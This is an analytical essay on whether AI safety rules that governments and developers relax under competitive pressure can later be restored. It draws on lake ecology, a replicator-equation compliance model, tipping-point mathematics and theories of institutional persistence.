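# Hysteresis and tipping points in AI governance: can relaxed safety rules be restored?

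## What it would mean for a safety rule to be lost and hard to restore

AI governance is the set of laws, government orders, international agreements and company policies meant to limit harm from artificial intelligence. A safety rule is any single requirement within that set. Governments and companies have adopted many safety rules since 2023 and later relaxed some, partly because they feared falling behind rivals who had no such rules. Whether a relaxed rule can be restored is a question about hysteresis, a term from physics that ecologists and economists also use. A system shows hysteresis when reversing the change that disturbed it is not enough to return it to its earlier state.

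Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) has promised to test every new model for two months before releasing it. Its rivals have made no such promise and release sooner. After losing customers for a year, the company drops the promise. Later, competition eases, perhaps because investors have become cautious, and a two-month delay would cost the company no more than it did when it made the promise. Would the company then resume the two-month tests?

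Relaxing a safety rule in a hard year is a mistake that people can correct later if the rule comes back once the pressure eases. If it doesn't come back, relaxing it does more harm than it seemed to at the time, which strengthens the case for adopting rules early and defending them before the pressure arrives.

Competitive pressure here means what a developer or a state loses by complying with a safety rule when its rivals may not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains on its adversaries by giving up AI rules. It argues that the belief is mistaken, because the technology spreads so quickly that the adversaries soon have the same dangerous capabilities. The belief can still influence policy. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that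 competition directly shapes the options that AI policymakers pursue, and gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an example of an institute whose direction it can shift. That is one person's judgment, and it concerns how rules weaken, not whether they recover.

### Who makes AI rules, and how firmly they bind

Legislatures make the firmest safety rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Removing that power takes new EU legislation or a court ruling.

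Executive orders are quicker to issue and to revoke. A US president can sign one without Congress, but it mainly directs federal agencies and applies to companies only through powers Congress has already granted. The next president can revoke it on their first day in office, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 AI order.

The managers who write a company's published commitment can also rewrite it, and outsiders can do little in response beyond embarrassing the company, or bringing a consumer-protection case if the public statement was deceptive. But legislation can make such commitments enforceable. A statute that California passed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties if they don't.

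Treaties bind only the states that ratify them, and most let a state leave after giving notice. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, works this way. The declarations that governments sign at AI summits create no legal duty.

A safety rule can be lost without being repealed if a government postpones it, narrows it or stops enforcing it. We therefore need to track both the rule's text and its compliance share, which is the fraction of developers that follow it. Restoring the text achieves little if no developers comply.

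### A lake that stayed murky

Ecologists have long tried to restore damaged ecosystems, and their standard example is the shallow lake. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes what usually happens. The lake starts out clear, with plants growing on the bottom. Sewage and farm runoff add phosphorus, which feeds algae, but the water hardly changes for a long time. Past some level of phosphorus, the lake turns murky quite suddenly and most of the plants disappear. The lake stays murky even after people cut the phosphorus to its level before the collapse.

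In this example, the lake's state is the clarity of its water and the extent of its plants. The incoming phosphorus is an outside condition because it affects the lake but the lake does not affect it. The water stays clear because of a feedback, a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Plants keep the sediment down and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get the light they need. The murky lake has its own feedback. Without plants, fish eat those animals and stir up mud as they feed on the bottom, so no light reaches new seedlings.

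Clear and murky are therefore both stable states, meaning that the lake returns to whichever one it is in after a small disturbance. Over a middle range of phosphorus either state can persist, and which one does depends on the lake's history. This is called bistability. A tipping point is a threshold past which the system's own feedback moves it to another stable state. Return is difficult when there is hysteresis, which means that the threshold for restoring a state differs from the threshold for losing it. Passing a tipping point does not by itself make return difficult, and Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) explicitly allows for reversible tipping points.

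Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its underwater meadows around 1970, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per liter, according to *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues. The authorities cut the inflow of phosphorus by about two thirds in 1979, but the plants began to return only around 1990, when the concentration had fallen below 0.10. The whole lake was clear again from 1996.

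For a safety rule, the compliance share corresponds to clear water. The outside conditions are competitive pressure and enforcement, meaning the penalty or reward that makes complying worthwhile whatever others do. The feedback may be mutual support, which is how much easier complying becomes as others comply. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) asserts something similar, that companies will be more willing to develop safety measures if their competitors face the same standards. If mutual support is strong, a rule has two thresholds. The holding threshold is the least enforcement that keeps an existing rule working, and the restoring threshold is the least that brings a lost one back. Hysteresis means that the restoring threshold is higher.

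Feedback alone does not guarantee a second stable state. Scheffer and colleagues note that deep lakes may respond smoothly to phosphorus where shallow ones do not. Whether shallow lakes have two stable states is now disputed too. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found that they did not fall into two groups by chlorophyll-a, a pigment that tracks the amount of algae. In the 99 lakes with five years of records, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae for single years and 83% for five-year averages. This is what one would expect if algae simply follow phosphorus and the rest of the variation is weather and noise.

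This seriously weakens the general claim, but perhaps weakens the Lake Veluwe example less. Algae there fell promptly after 1979, to about a quarter of their peak, but stirred-up mud kept the water dark, and chlorophyll measurements don't detect mud. Still, short, noisy lake records once looked convincing, which is a reason for caution when drawing conclusions from two or three years of AI policy.

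### Four reasons a rule might stay away

We can conclude very little from the fact that a safety rule has disappeared and not come back, because at least four different situations lead to the same result.

Recovery may simply be slow. After people reduced the phosphorus flowing into a set of lakes, most of the lakes took 10 to 15 years to settle at a new phosphorus level because the sediment kept releasing stored phosphorus (Jeppesen 2005). Legislatures are slow too, and a law that returns four years after the pressure eases has still returned without any extra push.

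In hysteresis proper, waiting does not restore what was lost, but pushing conditions back further does. Other losses are permanent. Scheffer and colleagues describe cloud forests, whose trees draw water out of passing clouds. If the trees are cut, the ground can become too dry for a forest to regrow. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) likewise treats separately the lakes that no reduction in phosphorus will restore by itself. An AI rule can be permanently lost when what it protects is gone. For example, a rule that a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) must stay secret has nothing left to protect once a company has published them.

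The simplest possible explanation for a safety rule that stays lost is that conditions never returned to what they were before. If developers are still competing as fiercely as ever, the rule's absence is no more surprising than the murkiness of a lake that farms are still polluting.

| Situation | Has the pressure returned to its earlier level? | What one would observe | What would bring the rule back |
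|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | Yes | The rule returns late | Time |
| Hysteresis | Yes | The rule stays away | Less pressure or more enforcement than before the loss, or a large shock |
| Permanent loss | Yes, and well below it | The rule stays away at every level | No change in pressure or enforcement |
| Conditions never returned | No | The rule stays away | Unknown; earlier conditions might be enough |

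We can tell them apart by testing whether the rule returns after conditions return to their earlier level, but this test is hard to run. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) reviewed 35 relevant ecological experiments. Thirteen found alternative stable states, eight found none, and fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they ended too soon. To count as stable, a state had to last until every organism present at the start had died and been replaced. Ten of the twelve conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative stable states, compared with three of the nine in the field, where conditions vary as they do in politics.

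No one has set an equivalent waiting time for judging whether a relaxed rule is lost. For a law, a reasonable minimum seems to be one change of government, and for a company's promise, a few generations of models. By that standard, most of the relaxations of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to judge.

A system that responds slowly can also appear to show hysteresis. If conditions worsen and improve faster than the system can follow, it will decline and recover along different paths even if it has only one stable state. *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* describes laboratory communities in which the two paths differed although the change was continuous, with no jump between states. Faassen, Veraart and colleagues (2015), in *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, did find two stable states in cyanobacteria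 under strong light, but they warn that such systems change so slowly that an observer may misjudge which state a system is in.

The hardest problem for AI is deciding what counts as an outside condition. Schröder and colleagues count a factor only if the system does not affect it in turn. Phosphorus inflow meets this test, but the intensity of the AI race meets it only in part, because when one developer drops a rule, it becomes harder for the others to keep it. The race may then stay fierce partly because the rule is gone, which would be hysteresis, but an observer may conclude that conditions never returned to their earlier state. Separating the two explanations requires judging competitive pressure by things the rule does not control, such as the number of rivals or the supply of investment, and counting the rest as mutual support. Neither can be measured as precisely as phosphorus.

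### When something else brings the rule back

Lake Veluwe did recover, but other things changed besides phosphorus. Between 1993 and 1998, commercial fishing reduced the bream, a fish that churns up the lake bottom, from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. A run of severe winters had earlier weakened the dominant algae. Ibelings and colleagues say they cannot be sure how recovery would have gone without the drop in bream, and that field data alone cannot prove cause and effect.

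A safety rule can likewise return because of a change in some condition other than the one that drove it out, most obviously fear of harm. After a bad accident, a legislature may pass a rule it had abandoned to stay competitive, even though competition is as strong as before. Carpenter and colleagues built a simulation with a similar dynamic. An elected board sets the pollution limit for a lake, and after each outbreak of very high phosphorus, voters choose more environmentalists, who keep the limit strict for an extended period. In time the individualists regain seats, and another outbreak eventually follows. The model is a deliberate caricature, but it illustrates why a rule's return doesn't prove that the pressure had eased or that hysteresis was absent.

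Whether the rule lasts after the fear fades is more informative. Scheffer and colleagues report that removing most of the fish from a murky lake just once can leave it clear for good, provided that the phosphorus is not too high. They call this shock therapy, and it works because the lake has a second stable state it can move to. A safety rule restored by a scare would be evidence of bistability if it outlasted the scare while competitive pressure stayed the same. If the rule weakens as people forget the scare, its strength was only rising and falling with public alarm.

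### The hypothesis that rules ratchet upward

A ratchet is a process that moves easily in one direction but not in the other. The worry so far has been a downward ratchet, in which safety rules are easy to remove and hard to restore. The opposing hypothesis is an upward ratchet, in which rules are easy to add and hard to remove.

There are good reasons to expect safety rules to last once they are adopted. Repealing a law takes as many votes as passing it. The agency that enforces the law has a staff and a budget to defend. Companies that have already paid to comply may prefer that newcomers pay too, and a politician who repeals a safety rule risks being blamed for the next accident, whatever its cause. On this view, the recent loosening of AI rules is temporary, and the serious mistake is to adopt a bad rule early, because lock-in will make it hard to replace even when another arrangement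 would be better.

In ordinary times, hysteresis looks the same as an upward ratchet. If the threshold for holding a rule is lower than the threshold for restoring it, an existing rule survives pressure that would have prevented its adoption. The two hypotheses differ in what happens after a rule has fallen. Under an upward ratchet, the rule should return before long without unusual effort, while under hysteresis it stays away until enforcement rises above the level that used to be enough. The answer may also depend on who made the rule. Votes, agencies and budgets protect a statute but not a company's promise, and the people who decide whether to keep that promise are the same people who feel the competitive pressure.

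## A simple mathematical model of rules under competitive pressure

A single equation can show how a safety rule could have a restoring threshold above its holding threshold, and how easily the gap between them can close. The model below is an illustration made for this text, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI developers. Its numbers follow from its assumptions and are not predictions about any real rule.

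### The equation

Suppose a safety rule applies to many developers, and each of them either follows it or doesn't, so that the compliance share x lies between 0 and 1. Whether complying pays depends on competitive pressure p, enforcement e and mutual support a, and it may help to think of all three as percentages of a developer's annual revenue. The compliance share then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(e + ax − p)

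The left side is the rate at which compliance changes. The last bracket is the net advantage of complying. A developer that complies gains e whatever the others do, gains ax from mutual support when a share x of the others comply, and loses p.

The factor x(1 − x) comes from imitation. Developers copy whichever conduct is more profitable, which requires examples of both. Change is therefore fastest when half of them comply and stops when all or none do. Game theorists call this a replicator equation. Under it, a rule nobody follows can never come back, however profitable it becomes, because there is nobody to copy. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok (2005), in *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space*, analyze the same equation in different notation, with an extra term, σ(1 − 2x), that removes this problem. σ (sigma) is the rate at which players switch sides for reasons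 unrelated to payoffs. For AI developers, those reasons might be a new chief executive, a merger or a mistake. Unless stated otherwise, we assume σ is tiny but not zero.

One unit of time in the model is how long a net advantage of 1 takes to multiply the ratio of compliers to non-compliers by about 2.7. The model does not set the length of this unit in months or years.

### Where the two thresholds come from

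When nearly all developers comply, x is close to 1 and the net advantage of complying is close to e + a − p. If e + a > p, the few developers that break the rule do worse than the rest and gradually return to complying, so full compliance is stable.

If almost nobody complies at the start, mutual support is close to zero. The net advantage of complying is then about e − p, so compliance can grow only if e > p. A large a doesn't help here, because a adds to the advantage only when others comply.

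If p lies between e and e + a, both full compliance and zero compliance are stable, which is bistability. What separates them is the share at which complying and not complying pay equally:

x* = (p − e)/a

Compliance rises to 1 if it starts above x* and falls to 0 if it starts below. It could in principle stay exactly at x*, but any disturbance would move it away.

An existing rule survives if enforcement is above the holding threshold, p − a, but a lost rule returns only if enforcement exceeds the restoring threshold, p. The gap between the thresholds is the amount of hysteresis, which in this model equals the amount of mutual support, a. With a = 2 and p = 2.5, an existing rule survives if enforcement is above 0.5, but a lost one returns only if enforcement exceeds 2.5, five times as much.

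### Once round the loop

Hold enforcement at 1 and mutual support at 2, and let pressure rise slowly from 0.5.

At first, pressure is below enforcement, and full compliance is the only stable state. When pressure passes 1, everyone still complies, but zero compliance also becomes stable, so if some accident destroyed the rule, it would stay destroyed. As pressure keeps rising, x* rises with it, to 50% at p = 2 and 75% at p = 2.5. Compliance is still full, but a smaller and smaller defection would bring the rule down. At p = 3, x* reaches 100%. Just past that point, even a single defector does better than the compliers. Others copy it, each departure weakens the mutual support, and compliance falls to almost nothing.

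Pressure then falls back to 2.5. Before the collapse, complying at this pressure brought a net gain of 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5. Now a developer that complied alone would get 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Enforcement and pressure are the same as before, but the other developers no longer comply. Pressure has to fall below 1 before a developer gains by complying alone and the rule can spread again.

Even then the return can be slow. At p = 0.9, compliance takes about 18 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%, while at p = 0 it takes fewer than 4. An observer who stopped watching after ten units at p = 0.9 would wrongly conclude that the rule was not coming back. Slow recovery is also hard to distinguish from hysteresis in the lake studies, but in this model the right answer is known.

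### Getting back without permanently higher enforcement

Suppose the rule has collapsed and conditions are e = 1 and p = 2.5. Raising enforcement above 2.5 would restore it. So would a joint move. If developers agree to resume compliance together and more than 75% of them do so, they pass x* and the rest follow. With ten developers, eight moving together would gain 0.1 each by complying and the rule would recover. Seven would lose 0.1 each and it would unravel. (Whether eight rivals could make such an agreement is a separate matter, and the equation has nothing in it about bargaining.)

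A government could also raise enforcement temporarily. With e at 3, compliance takes about 7 units of time to rise from 1% to 75%, after which enforcement can return to 1 without losing the rule. With e at 5, it takes about 2. Multiplying the extra enforcement by its duration gives roughly 14 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the shorter, stronger push costs less if cost is proportional to strength. Mark Kleiman argued for a similar approach to crime, called "dynamic concentration", in which authorities warn potential violators, then punish a few of them swiftly and heavily, hoping to tip a population from high violation to low. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* suggests using this approach against people who defraud insurers.

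Temporary measures can have permanent effects in other games too. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) shows that gradually taxing two players and then gradually removing the taxes can move them from a poor equilibrium to one that is better for both. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives a numerical example in which one player initially chooses a certain move about 5% of the time. After the tax on that player rises from zero to 80% and returns to zero, the player chooses that move 99.7% of the time.

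Wolpert and colleagues point out that the same mathematics also works in reverse. If a random shock knocks players off the good equilibrium, restoring the original conditions leaves them on a worse one. They suggest that a society may do well to stay away from points where this can happen, even if doing so lowers total welfare somewhat. For a safety rule, this would mean enforcing it more strongly than the minimum currently needed to keep it in place.

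### When the loop disappears

All of this depends on a being positive and fairly large, and there are several ways for it not to be.

If a = 0, the holding and restoring thresholds are both e = p, so a rule that falls when pressure passes 1 comes back when pressure drops below 1. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) analyzes a game of this kind, in which players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. Without incentives or random switching, the population ends up contributing nothing, wherever it starts.

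Mutual support (a) could be negative. If all but one of the developers follow a rule that slows them down, the remaining one may capture the whole market, and complying is then hardest when everyone else complies. With a = −2, e = 3.5 and p = 2.5, the system settles with half the developers complying from any starting point between the extremes, so there is no hysteresis loop. The mathematics doesn't rule this out for AI, and this possibility is perhaps the most important objection to applying the model with a positive a.

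Differences between developers matter as well. So far every developer has faced the same pressure and has copied its rivals. Suppose instead that each one compares its own costs and benefits, and that the cost of complying varies, spread evenly over a range of width w centered on p. A developer complies if e + ax is at least its own cost. The share willing to comply is then

F(x) = 1/2 + (e + ax − p)/w

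except that it cannot go below 0 or above 1. Compliance settles where F(x) = x. One extra percentage point of compliance makes a/w further points willing. If a is larger than w, each departure causes more than one further departure and compliance can collapse. If w is larger than a, each departure causes less than one, the chain dies out, and there is only one resting point for any given pressure.

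With e = 1, a = 2 and w = 4, that resting point is x = (3 − p)/2. Compliance falls in a straight line from 100% at p = 1 to zero at p = 3, and climbs back along the same line when pressure eases. The end points are the same as those of the loop, but at p = 2.5 a quarter of developers comply, whatever happened before. An uneven spread of costs can bring hysteresis back, because hysteresis depends on how many developers have nearly the same cost. If most of them are bunched together, each developer that switches may lead others to switch, even if the full range of costs is wide.

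Random switching shrinks the loop. If 1% of developers switch sides at random per unit of time, collapse occurs at p = 2.73 and recovery at p = 1.27. The loop disappears when the switching rate exceeds a/8, which is 25% here. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok find that, in a coordination game with slightly different payoffs, a switching rate above about 0.11 leaves only the better of two equilibria.

| Version of the model (e = 1) | Rising pressure ends full compliance at | Falling pressure restores it at |
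|---|---|---|
| a = 2, negligible random switching | 3 | 1 |
| a = 2, random switching at 1% | 2.73 | 1.27 |
| a = 2, own costs spread over a range of 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| a = 2, own costs spread over a range of 4 | Gradual decline from 1 to 3 | Gradual return from 3 to 1 |
| a = 0, negligible random switching | 1 | 1 |

### The same thing as a fold

Most of the mathematical literature on tipping uses a different equation, the fold:

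dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x can take any value, even a negative one, so it is no longer a share, and r stands for outside conditions. For a safety rule, r would be something like enforcement minus pressure, and a high x would mean the rule is working.

The system is in equilibrium where r = x³ − x. At r = 0 there are stable states at x = 1 and x = −1, with an unstable one between them at x = 0. As r falls, the upper stable state and the unstable state move closer together until they merge at x = 0.577, when r reaches −0.385. Below that value neither exists, so the system drops to the lower stable state. Raising r back to zero leaves the system in the lower state, which lasts until r reaches +0.385. There it merges with the unstable state, and the system jumps back to the upper one. These two thresholds, called folds, are at exactly r = ±2/(3√3).

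The compliance model differs slightly. Without random switching, the unstable share x* meets full compliance at p = 3 and the two exchange stability, but full compliance remains an equilibrium. If everyone complied, they would all keep complying because there would be no violators to imitate. A little random switching turns these crossings into folds, so general results about folds apply to the model near its thresholds.

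It also shows how little warning there is. With 1% switching, compliance is about 98% at p = 2.5 and still 93% at the brink of collapse. Anyone judging the rule's health by how many developers followed it would see nothing very alarming. (The small fluctuations around the average may carry more information, a possibility that belongs with the experimental evidence.)

### Three ways to tip

Slowly increasing pressure past a threshold is only one way to lose a rule. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping by bifurcation, by noise and by rate. A bifurcation, such as the one at p = 3, is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states. In bifurcation tipping, which is what happens on the loop, conditions change gradually until the state the system is in loses its stability.

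In noise tipping, conditions stay constant and a random shock pushes the system past the unstable threshold. At e = 1 and p = 2.5, any shock that takes compliance below 75% is enough. Such a shock would be very unlikely in a population of thousands, but if only ten developers matter, three abandoning the rules would be enough, and a couple of mergers and a change of management could cause that. Safety rules for frontier developers might therefore be quite vulnerable to random shocks.

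Noise also affects which state the system occupies in the long run. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok cite a proof that under small, persistent random shocks, such a system eventually spends almost all its time in the state with the larger basin (the range of starting points that lead to it). In the model, that state is compliance if x* is below 50% and non-compliance if x* is above 50%. With e = 1 and a = 2, x* is 50% at p = 2. At p = 2.5, a working rule is stable, but with persistent shocks the system would eventually spend almost all its time in non-compliance, though this could take far too long to matter in practice.

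In rate tipping, a system leaves its stable state because conditions change too quickly for it to keep up, even though it would have withstood the same change made slowly. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a ball in a valley. If the landscape moves sideways slowly, the ball stays at the bottom of the valley, but if the landscape moves fast, a hilltop can pass beneath the ball, which then rolls down the other side.

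As it stands, the compliance model cannot tip irreversibly just because pressure changes quickly, since its stable state, full compliance, stays at x = 1 whatever the pressure. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2015) prove in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* that, in systems with one variable, speed alone causes no irreversible tipping if every earlier position of the stable state lies within the basin of each later one. A state that never moves trivially meets this condition.

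But rate tipping appears once the model includes a regulator who reacts late. Suppose pressure rises from 2.5 to 4.5, and the regulator aims to keep enforcement 1.5 below pressure, so enforcement eventually rises from 1 to 3. Enforcement moves toward its target gradually, with a delay of about 5 units of time. Random switching is at 1%, so the rule fails if pressure stays more than 1.73 above enforcement. If pressure climbs evenly over 50 units, the gap never exceeds 1.7 and the rule survives. If pressure jumps by the full amount at once, the gap opens to 3.5, and within two units compliance falls below 70%, too low to recover when enforcement catches up. Pressure and enforcement end at the same levels in both cases. The delay of 5 units is invented, but something like this could plausibly happen when a legislature needs years to respond and competitors need months.

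### Crossing a threshold briefly

A system that crosses a threshold does not tip at once, and it may not tip at all if conditions reverse soon enough. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, show this with simple climate models. In their model of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, the threshold is 4°C of global warming. The circulation shuts down when warming exceeds the threshold by 1°C and takes about 3,500 years to settle back to 1.5°C. It survives an overshoot of 2°C when warming settles back in 1,150 years, because less time is spent above the threshold.

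The compliance model behaves similarly. With e = 1, a = 2 and random switching at 1%, the collapse threshold is 2.73. Suppose pressure starts a little below that, at 2.5, jumps to a higher level for a while and then drops back to 2.5. The rule survives if compliance is still above the unstable share, about 76%, when pressure drops.

| Pressure jumps from 2.5 to | Longest stay the rule survives (units of time) |
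|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 |

A jump to 5 for one unit does no lasting damage, whereas a jump to 3.2 for six units destroys the rule.

Recovery also depends on how far pressure falls afterwards. If pressure stays at 3.5 for four units of time, compliance drops to about 54%. Lowering pressure to 2.5 is then not enough, but lowering it to 2 brings the unstable share down to 50%, below the level of compliance, and the rule recovers. A government that acts late can sometimes make up for the delay by reducing pressure further.

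For gentle overshoots there is a general formula. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, show that a system near a fold avoids tipping if

d · R · t² ≤ 16

approximately, where R is the greatest distance past the threshold, t is the time spent past it, and d depends on how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances near the fold. Staying past the threshold for twice as long therefore requires a peak only a quarter as high. The formula assumes that conditions change slowly and trace a parabola, and *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that it holds only up to a certain size of overshoot. The jumps in the table are too large and sudden for it. In those three runs the excess over 2.73 multiplied by the time is roughly constant, between 2.3 and 2.6, so doubling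 the time halves the permissible excess.

So a rule can survive some lapses, contrary to a simple reading of the hysteresis hypothesis. If developers respond slowly, it could survive a season without enforcement, or a burst of competition after a rival's surprise release. But random disturbances make survival less certain, because they can tip a system even if conditions never cross the threshold. Links between rules might also make it less certain, if losing a rule in one country added to the pressure on another elsewhere. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the inverse-square law to a class of linked systems, but nobody has estimated such links for AI rules.

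### What the model assumes, and what nobody has measured

The model treats compliance as all or nothing, but real developers can comply partly, for example by testing an AI system for six weeks when they promised eight. The model also treats x as a smooth fraction, although a handful of companies train the most capable systems and one of them can matter more than the rest together. Finally, it assumes that mutual support increases linearly with x and is equally strong whether x is rising or falling. If dismantling a safety team is quicker than rebuilding one, recovery will be harder than the equation implies.

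The model also assumes that enforcement stays the same when compliance collapses. An agency with a fixed number of inspectors can pursue one violator closely but not twenty, so the penalty each violator expects may fall as violations spread. In the model, that would count as additional mutual support and widen the hysteresis loop. The equation takes mutual support as given and does not explain where it comes from in actual institutions.

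Nobody has measured *a* for AI developers, and there is no firm evidence even of its sign. The nearest thing to a test is a laboratory game in Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate payoff, but added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which nearly doubled the odds, as we would expect if *a* were positive.

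This finding is only suggestive. It came from an exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses failed, and the participants were people playing for small stakes, not companies with boards and investors. They may also have copied an opponent's unsafe choice out of retaliation or fear of falling behind, rather than because safe conduct had become more costly.

One of the failed hypotheses is also a problem for the model. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often participants chose the unsafe option. This private risk works much like a penalty, and in the equation every increase in e counts in full. If developers respond as weakly to penalties as these participants did to risk, keeping a rule and restoring a lost one would both take more enforcement than the model predicts.

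Competitive pressure has also not been measured, at least in units that could be compared with a fine. Nor has the spread of compliance costs across developers. When costs differ, the model has hysteresis only if *a* exceeds that spread, so determining whether a loop exists requires estimates of both. The rate of random switching and the length of the model's time unit are also unknown. Without the latter, no one can tell whether a lapse of eighteen months counts as a brief overshoot or a long one.

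## Models of why laws and institutions persist

The compliance model assumes mutual support without explaining it. Economists and political scientists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce it, and others that would separate the holding and restoring thresholds even if developers ignored each other. Most of these theories address other subjects, such as crime, the spread of technologies, the survival of import tariffs and firms' investment decisions, so we have to infer which way each would push an AI safety rule.

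### Increasing returns

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that political arrangements tend to become harder to leave the longer people use them. In a process with increasing returns, each step in one direction makes another in the same direction more likely, because staying becomes more attractive relative to switching. For example, suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at almost any value, and the early draws affect it most. Adding a black ball cuts the share of red from 50% to 33% when the urn holds two balls, but only from 50% to 49.95% when it holds 1,000, evenly split.

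Following the economist Brian Arthur, Pierson lists four sources of increasing returns: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. All four could apply to a safety rule. A government has to set up a regulator only once. Testers get faster with practice. A common testing standard becomes more useful as more developers adopt it, and a developer is more willing to comply if it expects its rivals to. Coordination and expectations are more or less what the compliance model calls mutual support. Set-up costs and learning instead make complying cheaper over time, whatever rivals do.

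Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence. Badly run agencies, unlike badly run firms, seldom have competitors that can take their customers, and it is hard to tell which policy caused which result. Changing a policy also creates difficulties for politicians now, while the benefits often arrive after they have left office. When an adviser asked Ronald Reagan's budget director in 1981 to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the director declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem."

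Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that people get stuck with bad arrangements as often as theories of path dependence imply. They accept that early choices have lasting effects and that some turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. They count an outcome as inefficient only if people could feasibly have avoided it or could correct it now. Such an outcome can occur in a market only if somebody knows of a better option but nobody finds a way to profit by moving people to it.

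Liebowitz and Margolis use an example of firms choosing between two towns to show how landowners could prevent lock-in. The first firm to arrive would earn 10 in town A and only 4 in town B, but B becomes the better place once many firms have settled there. If 100 firms are expected, a landowner in A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract them, and a landowner in B up to 2,090. B's landowner can outbid A's, so the firms end up in the better town. Liebowitz and Margolis also reject a favorite example of lock-in, the victory of VHS video recorders over Betamax. The two formats were technically similar, but VHS tapes offered the longer recording time that buyers wanted.

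Pierson replies that this argument hardly applies to institutions, because nobody can patent a good regulator or raise venture capital to build one. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves write that less is known about lock-in outside markets. Pierson's reply seems right for AI safety rules. Most of the people a rule protects are not paying the developer anything, so no developer could collect the value of their safety and use it to pay rivals to comply. But the objection is still a useful check against mistaking a rule that isn't worth restoring for one that can't be restored.

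Increasing returns entrench whatever has been in place for a long time, whether that is a rule or the lack of one. Many AI safety rules date from 2023 or later, so they have had little time to become entrenched, and if a rule were dropped for a long time, its absence would become entrenched instead. Governments can sometimes make everyone switch at once, as Britain's did with metric units, but Pierson expects this to be rare where switching is expensive.

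### Beneficiaries who invest and then defend the rule

Coate and Morris (1995) point out in *Policy Persistence* that a common explanation for why policies last, that the people who benefit lobby to defend them, is incomplete. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they were presumably strong enough to obtain one, so the subsidy would exist today even if nobody had introduced it in the past. For its past introduction to make a difference, having the subsidy must change the incentives.

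One explanation for why policies persist is that people spend money to take advantage of a policy, which makes it worth more to them. In an invented example, a consultancy earns 10 a year from ordinary software testing. It could audit AI systems instead, which would earn 16 a year if the law required audits and 5 if it did not. Switching its staff in either direction costs 3. Before the law exists, the consultancy would gain 16 − 3 − 10 = 3 in the first year from its adoption, so it will spend up to 3 lobbying for it. Once the consultancy has moved into audits, it would respond to repeal by moving back, because it would earn 10 − 3 = 7 that year rather than 5. That is 9 less than the 16 it would earn under the law, so it will spend up to 9 to keep the law. The difference between the two lobbying limits is 6, twice the switching cost.

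If persuading the legislature costs 5, the consultancy will pay to keep an existing law but not to introduce a new one. The holding and restoring thresholds therefore differ even if developers ignore one another. In Coate and Morris's model, the price of persuasion also falls once the firm has moved, because the politician cares somewhat about total wealth and the firm would waste money moving back if the law were repealed.

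The mechanism may protect a rule while it is in force and obstruct its return once it has been relaxed. A rule creates auditors and compliance departments that want to keep it, which seems to favor an upward ratchet. But after the rule is relaxed, the mechanism works just as well for its opponents. A developer that plans its products and release dates around the absence of mandatory tests will pay more to prevent their return than it would have paid to avoid them originally. Frontier developers also have far more money than auditors.

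Coate and Morris's result requires a politician who cares about both public welfare and personal gain, since an entirely public-spirited one would never adopt the wasteful policy and an entirely selfish one always would. It also requires a public too disorganized to lobby. The wasteful policy might not persist if voters responded to it by electing somebody less open to lobbying.

Politicians may reject a policy that would help everyone for a while if they foresee that it will persist. For instance, a government might reject an emergency AI rule because it expects never to get rid of it. Sunset clauses (expiry dates written into laws) are meant to solve this problem.

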